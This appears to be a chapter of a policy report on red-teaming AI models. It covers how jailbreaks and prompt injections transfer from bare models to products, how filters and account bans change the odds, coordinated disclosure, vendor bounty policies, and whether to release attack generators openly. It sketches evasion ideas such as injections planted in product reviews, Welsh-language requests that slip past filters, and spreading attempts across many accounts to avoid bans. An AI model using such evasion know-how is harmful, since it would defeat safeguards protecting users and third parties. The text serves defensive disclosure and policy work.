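The 53.7% is less impressive beside the nearest thing to a control, AgentHazard's own published attacks, which succeeded 65.2% of the time in Claude Code and 54.8% in Codex. On DTap, the published attacks did slightly better than the new system's own concepts. The system's advantage over published attacks therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, though it was clear on AgentHazard and AgentDyn when the concepts came from the same setting.

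The 88% result is the most worrying one for decisions about what to release. A team that withholds its attack texts but publishes a good explanation of why they work may still be giving a capable language model most of the information required to produce working attacks.

### What a product adds

A deployed product surrounds the model with instructions, tools and permissions, and often with filters that check inputs and outputs. Its provider may also monitor accounts, limit their message rate, and close those that look malicious. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these stopped an attack, so Meade and colleagues excluded commercial models from their main analysis. The competition avoided the problem by asking vendors to switch off their filters, so its results are for models without them. It also let attackers see the full conversation before the injection, which real attackers rarely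 can.

The software around a model can make an attack more or less likely to work. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, AgentHazard's published attacks on Kimi-K2.6 succeeded 62.2% of the time in Claude Code and 36.7% in Codex. DTap's attacks on the same model succeeded 36.7% of the time in Claude Code and 58.2% in Codex. A bare model is therefore not reliably easier or harder to attack than the product built on it.

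Filters usually help. The same paper tested Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose filter, on attacks that had succeeded about 76% of the time on AgentHazard, and the filter reduced this to about 49%. But the attacks were written without the filter in mind, and an attacker who knew about it would probably do better. The meaningless suffixes of 2023 are an extreme case, since they look so strange that even a crude filter may catch them, so their success on bare models overstates the danger to a product with such a filter.

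Monitoring and bans matter most against attackers who rely on many attempts. In the earlier example, the attacker had 50 attacks that each had a 9% chance of working. If the provider adds a filter that catches 80% of attacks, whether or not they would have worked, the chance per attempt falls to 1.8%, but the attacker still has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If the provider also closes the account after the third blocked message, the chance of succeeding before then is only about 6.5%.

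An attacker with ten accounts gets back to about 49%, so this protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. It also does little against an attacker who perfects one reliable attack on a surrogate and sends it once. Transfer is most valuable to that kind of attacker, because all the failed attempts happen on a computer the provider can't see. Prompt injections arrive through an innocent customer's documents, so there may also be no attacker's account to close.

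None of the studies above measured how much each of these layers contributes in a commercial product, so a published transfer rate between bare models is best read as evidence about one layer of the product. A later section covers GPT-Red's vending-machine test.

### Why results expire

Even small changes to a model can ruin an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues tuned an image to attack a model that had been trained for one pass through its data, then tried the image on later versions of the same model. The attack scored about 87.5% on the original version and about 40% on the version trained for three passes, which scored about 30% without any attack. The extra training had removed most of the attack's effect, although nobody had tried to fix the weakness.

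Success rates change more between model generations. The competition's 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have trained the newer model to resist injections, or the attacks may have suited the older one better, since many came from people attacking it. Settings also affect the success rate. Against Kimi K2, 35% of the attacks succeeded without its reasoning mode and 30% with it.

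A developer can also repair a hosted product without changing its name. Meade and colleagues saw little transfer to GPT-4 a year after the 2023 paper reported a 34.5% success rate for one suffix. A patch, a newer version of GPT-4, or chance in the search may explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell which. Publishing an attack makes a patch more likely. The competition's organizers gave developers the attacks on their own models, so those attacks are now a poor test of whether the models have improved in general.

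When an old attack stops working, the weakness may be gone, or the attack's text may just no longer fit the updated product. After each major update, the team should therefore replay its fixed set of attacks and also measure again how much effort it takes to find a new one. If the old attacks' success rate falls from 45% to 5% but new ones take nearly as much effort to find as before, publishing the old texts has become fairly safe, but publishing the generator has not.

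Deployed products can change after a test, so any published transfer rate should come with the date, the settings used, and the exact model version where the provider reveals it. A 0% rate from last spring is very weak evidence about the product on sale today.

### Running the test without hurting anyone

A test on a live product needs permission, as the section on the law explained. It also needs planning, because a team that chooses what to count after seeing the results can produce almost any transfer rate it wants. The British team and the retailer might proceed as follows.

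The team first finalizes a list of attacks that worked on its copy, along with plain requests as controls. It decides how often to run each one and how to judge success. Then it runs the attacks and controls in random order, so that an update halfway through the test affects both equally.

Next it needs goals that are forbidden but harmless. The retailer could put an invented code word in the assistant's private instructions and tell the assistant never to reveal it. An attack that extracts the word reveals a failure without producing anything dangerous. Developers usually put more effort into blocking weapons advice than into protecting code words, so the result may overstate how easily the same attacks would get dangerous answers. If the team needs to test for dangerous answers too, it should work with the model's developer and keep the logs private.

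The placement of a prompt injection matters as much as its instructions. An injection posted in a public product review could reach real customers' assistants or another company's agent that visits the page, so the retailer should provide reviews that only the team's test accounts can see, and remove them afterwards. The harmful action can be a fake order in an account that cannot pay for anything.

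The team learns the most by turning on the product's protections in stages. It attacks the bare model first, then adds the retailer's instructions and tools, and finally the filters. If 40% of the attacks work on the bare model, 25% with the instructions and tools, and 3% with the filters, the retailer knows that it depends heavily on the filters and that a way around them would be serious. A private test version of the assistant is the best place to run these stages, as long as a smaller run on the live product confirms that the two behave alike.

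Account controls are harder to test realistically. If the retailer exempts the team's accounts from bans, the team can finish its measurements, but its results apply only to an attacker who never gets caught. The retailer can solve this by recording when it would normally have closed each account. The team can then report two figures from the same run, one for all attempts and one for attempts made before that time. It should also spread its 20,000 test prompts over the week so that they don't delay customers.

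## Reporting weaknesses to the affected developers

A team whose attacks work on a real product should tell the product's developers before anyone else. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the weakness privately and publishes after an agreed time or a fix. The practice began with ordinary software, and parts of it work poorly when the product is a language model and the finder has a program that can write hundreds of attacks in a weekend.

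### How software security does it

The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, who triages it by checking that it is real and deciding how urgent it is. The vendor then writes a fix while both sides keep the flaw secret, a period called the embargo. When the fix is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory that tells customers to install it, often with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalog. The finder can then publish too.

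Directus' *AI Is Straining Vulnerability Disclosure for Maintainers* describes how one software company handles the vulnerability reports it receives. Its staff check every report by hand, and between 2023 and 2025 about two in five reports led to a published advisory. Most of the others were false alarms or configuration problems.

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled flaws that affect many vendors, such as a flaw in a component they all use. It takes the report, works with the affected vendors on fixes and an embargo, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave value this arrangement because no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. In the older practice they describe, an embargo lasted a few months, and the finder could still discuss the flaw privately with other affected parties.

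An embargo protects people only while nobody else finds the flaw. A contributor to Openwall's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion about open-source security, points out that if the next finder is honest, the vendor gets a duplicate report, but if it's a criminal, attacks begin while the first finder is still keeping quiet. For example, if criminals had a 10% chance each month of finding the same flaw, they would have a 27% chance of finding it during a three-month embargo. If AI tools raised the monthly chance to 40%, the three-month chance would rise to 78%.

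A team whose generator combines public techniques should assume that other people can build something similar. Long embargoes are therefore probably a poor fit for its findings. If three researchers report the same jailbreak to a developer within a month, an attacker may well have found it too, and the developer should tell all three about the duplicate reports.

### What changes when the product is a model

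A single attack may work on models from a dozen companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a new reporting tool, found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The finder therefore has to contact each company, but every additional recipient could leak the attack. If each of 12 companies independently has a 3% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 31%. The embargo also has to last until the slowest company has fixed the weakness.

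Reports about weaknesses in models are harder to check than reports about software flaws, because a software flaw usually behaves the same way every time, while a jailbreak may work on one attempt in ten. An unannounced update to a hosted model can also prevent the finder from reproducing an attack that worked a month earlier.

A developer's fix may be only partial, like Anthropic's classifier for the Fable 5 jailbreak. To stop an attack, the developer often has to choose how many legitimate requests to refuse.

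An attack generator makes it especially hard to say when the disclosure process has ended, because the team may find new attacks after every fix. If each new attack restarted the embargo, the team might never be able to publish.

### From 600 attacks to three reports

Suppose the British university team from the earlier example has 600 attack texts that worked on the retailer's shopping assistant. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If the team sends 600 reports and a reviewer spends half an hour on each, the review takes 300 hours. Reviewers are already short of time. Directus received 230 security reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 39 in all of 2025. According to a contributor to the Openwall discussion, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had to cancel their bug bounty because of worthless AI-written submissions. The organization that runs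 the CVE catalog held a public forum on how AI affects disclosure (CVE Program, *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes*, 2026).

The team should therefore group the attacks by the weakness they use. Similar wording is a poor guide, because two very different texts can exploit the same weakness. It is better to change one feature at a time and see whether the attack stops working. If 38 of 40 attacks written in Welsh fail after the team translates them into English, the language is probably what matters. The result might look like this:

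| Suspected weakness | Attack texts | Success per attempt | Success without the attack | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys instructions hidden in product reviews | 410 | 35% | 0% | Retailer and model supplier |
| The model stops refusing late in long conversations | 150 | 12% | 1% | Model supplier |
| The filter misses forbidden requests in Welsh | 40 | 60% | 2% | Whoever runs the filter |

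The success rates should come from a fresh run rather than the one used to select the attacks. The team's grouping of attacks by weakness is only a hypothesis, because the team can't see inside the supplier's model. If a fix for the long-conversation attacks also stops the Welsh ones, the team had counted one weakness as two.

Each report should also identify exactly what the team tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, because the same model may behave differently on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. The team should also state that a program produced the attacks, as some vendors ask researchers to do.

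**The recipients of the first report** should include both the retailer and the supplier. The retailer decides what the assistant may do with customers' orders, so it can limit the damage from hidden instructions even if the model keeps obeying them. The supplier can train the model to resist them. If the attacks also worked on the team's open-weight surrogate, the team should tell the surrogate's developer too, although a fix will reach only later versions.

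Other developers' models may also have the long-conversation weakness. The team may not have permission to test those models, but it can still warn their developers, as long as it says it hasn't tried the attack on them. It should read each company's terms before reporting to any of them, because some bounty programs require researchers to keep everything they submit secret. A team that reports to one of those programs first may lose the right to warn the other developers.

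The first message to a general inbox can describe the problem in a sentence, give the proposed publication date and ask for a secure channel, but it shouldn't contain an attack. The team then sends one or two working attack texts for each weakness, preferably with a harmless goal such as extracting the retailer's invented code word. For tests that produced dangerous answers, it can send the account name and the time of each session instead of the answers, because the developer can look up the conversations in its own logs. If a test produced material that shows child sexual abuse, the team should instead stop and contact the responsible authority, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even if a model made it.

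The team might propose to publish 90 days after reporting the weakness. It should ask for a date rather than promise to wait for a complete fix, which may never come. The two sides can agree to extend the period if the developer is making real progress and to shorten it if criminals start using the attack. The report should also mention anything the team has already said about the weakness in public. Organizations that handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that earlier disclosure affects how urgently they act, yet only two of the 12 reporting systems in their audit included a question about it.

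To test the fix, the team needs attacks that the developer hasn't seen. It could give the developer 200 of the 410 texts with hidden instructions and keep the other 210 until after the fix. If the success rate of the first set then falls from 35% to 1%, but the second set still succeeds 28% of the time, the developer has mostly learned to recognize the texts it received. If both sets fall to 1%, the fix covers the known form of the weakness, and the team can run the generator again to see how much effort a new attack takes. Either way, the team should hand over the remaining texts after the retest.

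New attacks from that last run can go into a new report with its own publication date. The team can still publish its findings on the original weakness on the original date, unless the new attacks are so similar that those findings would reveal them. In that case, it can publish the dates and success rates and leave out how the attack works.

### What vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, but its data end in August 2025. The researchers took the vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner, then searched the vendors' websites, bug-bounty platforms and the standard files that list a website's security contact. They found 168 policies and classified what each covered. Two researchers independently labeled 100 excerpts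 to check the classification and mostly agreed.

Some 36% of the vendors had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Companies that make models did better: 8% had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI. For those policies that named a particular kind of weakness, Piao and colleagues counted how often the vendor accepted it:

| Weakness | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
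|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors are most willing to accept a report of an AI attack when the attack does what a conventional break-in would do. The university team could expect vendors to consider a report of a prompt injection that exposes customers' orders, but not of a jailbreak that produces forbidden instructions. The counts are small, since only eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, and a published policy doesn't always show what a company will do. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code, though its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

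Policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, most of them since 2023. A team should read the terms on the day it submits a report.

According to the study, Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty partly because it believes they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. It directs reports of them to other channels. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with model behavior "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

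The argument about the user's own session works for someone who gets a chatbot to swear, but not for someone who gets help with a weapon, because the victims are outside that session. The argument about fixes is better, but it is mainly an argument against paying for each jailbreak. FAR.AI's software found 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 at about $58 each, or about $26,000 in total. If the developer had offered $1,000 per jailbreak, it would have owed $448,000, even though many of them probably used the same few weaknesses. A developer could avoid this by paying once per weakness, or by paying nothing and still reading the reports.

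Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that these fixes need long-term effort, because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They tried the alternative Google offered in its products. Users could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but neither option had a place to explain the jailbreak method or any promise of a response.

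In August 2026, they published a wider complaint that most leading developers gave outsiders nowhere to report a jailbreak. They found concrete reporting routes only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs, though SpaceXAI gave an email address for problems with its models. Barton-Cooper had used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

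Futurism reports that two researchers, Fire and Rokach, told the developers of several leading models about a universal jailbreak. Some developers never answered, and others replied that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect companies fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. That is possible, but an automated reply is just as consistent with a shortage of staff to answer reports. Their evidence on reporting is largely their own experience and the companies' published terms. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for some of these companies, so he sees more of the process than most outsiders but also has a professional interest in how it develops.

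### Open and confidential channels

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with routes for reporting jailbreaks, attach strict conditions to those involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply to join the bounty programs for these subjects and sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), and the company grades their findings by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms prohibit participants from discussing jailbreaks outside the program without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

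Anthropic's channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking is quite different in that anyone can use it without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may also report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. It set up the channel after the US government's order had taken the model offline, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference.

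Biology and software security differ in a way that could justify some extra control over publishing biology jailbreaks. When a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, the answer loses its value once the software's owner repairs the flaw, whereas a good answer about a pathogen stays useful to an attacker for years. Publishing a biology jailbreak before it is fixed would let people collect such answers, and publishing it afterward could still help them attack other companies' models or find a variant that the fix missed. A company that provides access and money for this work therefore has good reason to want control over the results.

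Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak openly, and they would let NDAs cover the full prompts and the harmful answers. But they want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, and to inform governments and other affected developers. The danger of a leaked prompt is a weak reason to keep a competitor ignorant of a weakness in its own product, or to hide from the public that a jailbreak existed.

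They also argue that strict terms can cause the leaks they are meant to prevent. A researcher who refuses the NDA or doesn't get into the program may post the jailbreak on social media instead. They quote one would-be participant in an OpenAI biology bounty who worked in the area but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers react this way, and some people would post jailbreaks under any terms because they enjoy the attention.

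"General terms" also needs a careful definition. A description such as "a universal biology jailbreak of this model, reported in March and fixed in May" tells an attacker very little, but the *Agent Hacks Agents* experiments suggested that a clear account of the mechanism may reveal nearly as much as the prompt.

The grading may become more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to publish their criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework is a step toward shared criteria, but it covers only hacking and does not change the confidentiality of the biology programs.

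### One report for every affected developer

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, had proposed a more general solution in 2025. It asked AI researchers and companies to adopt three conventions from software security: standard reports, disclosure programs that coordinate on weaknesses shared by many systems, and safe harbors for researchers. In their summary of the proposal, Longpre and Appel add a Disclosure Coordination Center. They point out that reporting an attack before there is a fix is riskier when the attack also works on other systems, and that several companies in a supply chain may each control part of the fix.

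FLARE-AI, which some of the same researchers released in 2026, is an attempt to build the reporting part. They first audited 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organizations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Several of the tool's makers work for organizations whose systems they audited, which gave them useful knowledge but means the comparison is not fully independent.

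A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site does not accept the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which of the remaining questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30, including steps to reproduce the flaw and plans for publication.

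The tool turns the answers into a file that other organizations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected models and the type of flaw. For the long-conversation weakness, the university team would name the models and might see their developers, CERT/CC and some incident databases on the list. Reporters can choose who receives the file, or download it and send it themselves. The site selects likely recipients in advance, so the team should check the list before sending an attack that exploits an unfixed weakness, because a report to a public incident database doesn't need to include a working example.

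FLARE-AI stores no reports centrally by default, because a collection of unfixed weaknesses would attract attackers. The recipients' own systems are therefore the ones that need protection.

The release was much more modest than the plan. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called it a demo on 1 July and said it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For everyone else, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. One working connection is to CERT/CC, which can receive reports through VINCE, its platform for managing software vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC staff then review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected companies. They can also issue CVE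 numbers and public notes.

In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still considered the project early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part. Its makers have left for future research the question of whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. For now, a team can use the tool to write one complete report for all recipients, but should confirm that each recipient received it.

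Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Participating developers would pay for the bounties. The grading has a small precedent at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference, where participants submitted statistical evidence of a model's flaws and an independent panel settled disputes about their reports.

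A clearing house would have less power over a slow developer than CERT/CC has over a slow software company. A software vendor knows that the flaw will become public on the agreed date and that customers will be angry if there is no patch. A clearing house could hardly threaten to publish a working biology jailbreak. It could instead publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the time each developer takes to fix them, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. If one company took four days on average and another took four months, customers and regulators could act on that without seeing any prompts.

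## Releasing an attack generator openly

Once the affected developers have had time to respond, the team has to decide what to do with the generator itself. The simplest option is to put it online for anyone to use. Five well-known red-teaming tools were released this way, but the releases differ a great deal in what they include.

### What five public tools contain

NVIDIA's garak is a library of probes, which the company describes on the project's front page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. HarmBench is a test for comparing attack methods. Microsoft's toolkit PyRIT started as scripts that the company's red team wrote for its own work. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report in *PyRIT* that the team had used it in more than 100 operations. Promptfoo came from a startup that OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup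 Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026).

In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, invents a user and a situation, talks to the target model, and returns to an earlier point in the conversation if the target refuses. Another model scores the transcript. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Petri* (2025), the company built the tool mainly to find misbehavior such as deceiving users, but some scenarios test whether the target will help with a harmful request. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over development in 2026, publishes the current documentation, *Inspect Petri*.

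| Tool | What ships | What is missing | License | Were the attacks already public? | Does it need the maker's servers? | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Stored probes, search code, a small attacker model | A strong attacker model | Apache 2.0 | Mostly, but users can generate new ones | No | NVIDIA, December 2024 |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak templates, code that rewrites prompts, search code | An attacker model | MIT | Mostly, but an attacker model can write new ones | No | Lopez Munoz and colleagues, October 2024 |
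| Promptfoo | A command-line tool and code library | Paid features such as team dashboards | MIT | Largely known techniques | Probably, for red-teaming | Promptfoo, April 2026 |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful goals, 18 attack methods, a judge model | Some harmful details, copyrighted text | Open source | Yes, the methods come from earlier papers | No | Mazeika and colleagues, February 2024 |
| Petri | Over 170 scenarios, 38 scoring scales, the auditor's code | The auditor, target and judge models | MIT | Mostly not, since the makers wrote their own scenarios | No | Meridian Labs, May 2026 |

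Two entries rest on outside sources. SourceForge, which hosts copies of open projects, lists Petri's license as MIT. The answer on Promptfoo's servers is inferred from Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. Sacra says Promptfoo's core evaluations run entirely on the user's machine, but Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* adds that the free plan allows 10,000 red-teaming probes a month. Promptfoo could hardly enforce that limit without some contact with its own servers. If it has that contact, it could cut off a user it suspected of attacking other people's products, which the makers of a fully local tool can't do.

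The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses let anyone use, change and share software for any purpose. Developers who release an attack generator under either license can't choose who uses it or recall copies. AppSec Santa, a site about security software, still listed garak under Apache 2.0 after garak's February 2026 release.

The most important thing missing from these releases is a strong attacker model. Garak's attacker model is based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Its developers trained it on conversations in which people got a chatbot to say something toxic, and in the December 2024 version that was the only goal it could pursue. It got toxic replies 2.9% of the time from GPT-4 and 26.7% from OPT 6.7B, an open-weight model. PyRIT and Petri leave the user to choose an attacker model, so both improve whenever a better model comes out, as the penetration-testing agents did.

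Meridian Labs warns Petri's users that a provider hosting their attacker model may close their account if it generates too many harmful requests. An attacker can avoid this by running an open-weight model, but the target may still filter the prompts. *garak* could not finish testing Cohere's models because the company's service rejected the toxic prompts.

### What the makers wrote about misuse

Garak's makers believe the tool will make AI safer overall if people report what they find, and they cite a 2021 review of ways to disclose vulnerabilities as support. Lopez Munoz and colleagues cite the same review in PyRIT's disclaimer. The review reasonably supports reporting weaknesses, but not giving everyone a tool to find them, because a criminal who downloads garak won't report anything. Garak's makers also note that published exploits have prompted research into defenses against ordinary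 software attacks, but they offer no data on whether the same has happened with language models.

Garak has an option to automatically upload the weaknesses it finds to a public database. Even a well-meaning user who turns this on before contacting the developer may skip the private reporting that the makers' argument relies on.

In PyRIT's disclaimer, Microsoft asks people to use the tool legally and ethically, and says it does not support malicious use. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, quotes a remark that more powerful tools can do more good or more damage, and says this is central to PyRIT. The team released PyRIT anyway, hoping other organizations would use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

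Before releasing HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues removed details from its harmful goals that might have helped someone carry them out. For tests of copyrighted text, they published only hashes, which the judge can use to recognize a passage but which don't contain the text. They still acknowledged that their work could inform more sophisticated attacks.

HarmBench's choice of goals shows why this is difficult. It was designed to include goals for which a language model would help more than a search engine. To check this, one researcher searched Google for answers to 20 goals from each of three collections. The searches succeeded for 55% and 50% of the goals from two older collections, but for none of the HarmBench goals that come with detailed background material. Attacks also succeeded considerably more often on these detailed goals than on others. The goals most informative to a developer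 are therefore also the ones for which a working attack would most help a criminal.

Anthropic released Petri because it wanted more people to audit models and thought existing methods took too much engineering effort. Its announcement discusses several limitations, such as unrealistic scenarios and inconsistent scores, but doesn't list misuse by attackers among them. Petri's current documentation has a short note on responsible use, which is mostly about how users can avoid losing their accounts.

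Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, give a more commercial reason in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. They say they had found that security and safety testing was the biggest obstacle to launching AI products, especially at large companies. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project alongside features for its business platform. According to Sacra, the free version is Promptfoo's main way of finding paying customers. That would give the company a reason to keep its tool open even if the security argument were weak.

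### Who needs the tool to be open

One argument for openness is that small developers can't afford their own red team. The home page of garak says the tool aims to "lift the LLM security poverty line". According to its makers, even experienced testers before garak had to rely on researchers to publish their code, and much of that code needed significant changes to run on another system.

Many people use these tools. Webster and D'Angelo, the founders of Promptfoo, counted more than 350,000 developers who had used Promptfoo, including 130,000 active each month, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. They don't say how many users outside those large companies work for small firms. The figures also don't show how many users fixed the problems they found.

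Microsoft's Phi-3 models provide better evidence of repairs. Before releasing them, the company's red team spent six weeks preparing test prompts and trying them on successive versions, using PyRIT in every part of the evaluation. After each round, the developers trained the model again to fix what the testers had found, and harmful answers became significantly less common in all 15 categories of harm tested. This shows that PyRIT is useful to a developer with time, staff and control of the model. It provides little evidence about the value of releasing PyRIT openly, because Microsoft could have done all of this work without publishing it.

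Outsiders have also built on these tools. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a system that AISI built on Petri to test coding agents. But AISI had used Petri before its public release, so a private arrangement might have been enough. Openness matters more for researchers to whom no company would think of offering private access.

A stronger argument for open release is that it lets people check each other's results. Mazeika and colleagues surveyed earlier papers on automated red-teaming and found at least nine different test setups, with few overlapping comparisons. They released their own judge model partly because a closed one might change without notice or disappear within a year.

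In one such check, Anthropic had five models take turns as Petri's judge, and GPT-5 seemed to favor its own family. It rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models mostly matched theirs. Anyone with Petri can repeat this test with other judges. Anthropic gave a similar reason for handing the project to Meridian Labs. It wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral, which is easier if no AI company controls the tool. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer on 8 May.

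To check a result, other researchers need the goals, the judge, the settings and usually the search code. They may also need the attack texts from that experiment, but they don't need a steady supply of new ones.

Defenders of open tools also say that skilled attackers can build their own. This is largely true of the tools in the table, since most of their attacks were already public. If NVIDIA withdrew garak, people could use other tools such as *Augustus* (2026), a scanner with more than 210 attacks that works with 28 model providers. Garak's license also lets anyone copy it.

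But an attack that was once public may no longer be easy to find. Some of PyRIT's jailbreak templates came from a website that has since gone offline. Microsoft included them, with permission from the person it credits, so people can now get them from a well-known toolkit instead of searching for old copies. The argument about skilled attackers also doesn't apply to people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who can use a finished tool but couldn't have built one.

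### How much packaging helps an attacker

Developers of attack generators say their tools are useful because they make attacks easier to run, which is also the best argument against releasing them. Lopez Munoz and colleagues write that PyRIT "lowers the barrier to entry for conducting adversarial ML attacks". They mean this as a benefit to security researchers, but it lowers the barrier for everyone else too. *garak*'s developers similarly want non-experts to be able to run attacks that previously existed only as awkward research code.

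PyRIT's history suggests that packaging can make sophisticated attacks easier to run. In the Phi-3 tests, the red team used PyRIT to imitate low-skilled attackers but carried out a more sophisticated kind of multi-step attack by hand. According to Microsoft's current PyRIT documentation, the tool now offers that kind of attack "with minimal setup" and has a graphical interface, which may help people who don't write code.

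Anthropic reports that one experiment on how models reason took its researchers more than an afternoon to build from scratch. A few months later, they recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. They may have saved much of this time because they already knew what to build and were experts who had helped make the tool. Petri's users still have to supply ideas, because the models Anthropic tried were poor at inventing realistic scenarios.

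None of these accounts measured how much packaging helps a novice, so neither side can yet say how much it matters. A fair test would divide people with basic programming skills into three groups and give each person a day to jailbreak a test model. One group would get the published papers, another the researchers' original code, and the third a packaged tool. If 20% succeeded with the original code and 40% with the packaged tool, the organizers would need about 80 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

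### When repairs outweigh the extra attacks

Opponents of release also point out that many companies will never run the tool, and that others won't be able to fix what it finds. By its founders' count, Promptfoo may not be used at nearly three quarters of Fortune 500 companies, although some of those will use another tool.

Fixing the model itself usually requires access to its weights. HarmBench describes a small open-weight model that was trained against a search attack for 16 hours on eight powerful graphics processors. The attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B, a model of similar size that was among the most resistant to attack. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently. The trained model also scored 6.0 on a test of general ability, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without this training.

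The retailer from the earlier example can't do any of this, because its shopping assistant runs on another company's model. It can limit the damage or change suppliers, but it can't remove the model's weakness.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Take 1,000 products with the same weakness (all numbers here are invented). After a team releases its tool, 30% of the owners run it and half of those can make a repair, which leaves 850 vulnerable products. The release reduces the expected number of successful attacks only if the risk to each remaining product rises by less than about 18%, because 1,000/850 is about 1.18. More generally, if a share s of the products gets repaired, the risk to each of the others can grow by a factor of up to

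1/(1 − s)

before the release does more harm than good.

If 800 of the products use models from a few suppliers, and those suppliers repair their models for every customer, s is 80%. The release would then make things worse overall only if the risk to the remaining products grew more than fivefold. Releasing the generator openly is therefore much easier to defend when a few companies can fix the problem for most products.

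But only repairs caused by the release should count in its favor. If private reports to the suppliers would have led to 750 of those 800 repairs anyway, 250 products would have remained vulnerable without the release, and 200 remain with it. The risk to each remaining product can then rise by only 25% before the release does more harm than good. A team that reports its findings privately first therefore has a weaker case for releasing the tool, even though its reports make products safer.

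The calculation treats all attacks as equally harmful and covers only one weakness. A generator that finds a new weakness every month could lead to many more repairs, or give attackers many more chances. Nobody has measured either effect for the tools in the table, so the makers' claim that openness helps on balance is plausible but unproven.

### A search method and a set of working attacks

Much of the disagreement about releasing red-teaming tools openly comes from treating them all alike. A method for searching for attacks and a collection of working attacks help different people, and the difference in who benefits grows over time.

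Mazeika and colleagues found that the suffix search from 2023, a typical method, took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a small model using one high-end graphics processor. An attacker targeting a commercial product also has to choose a surrogate model and hope that the attack transfers to the product. A developer can run the search directly on its own model and repeat it after every update, so the method generally helps developers more than it helps unskilled attackers.

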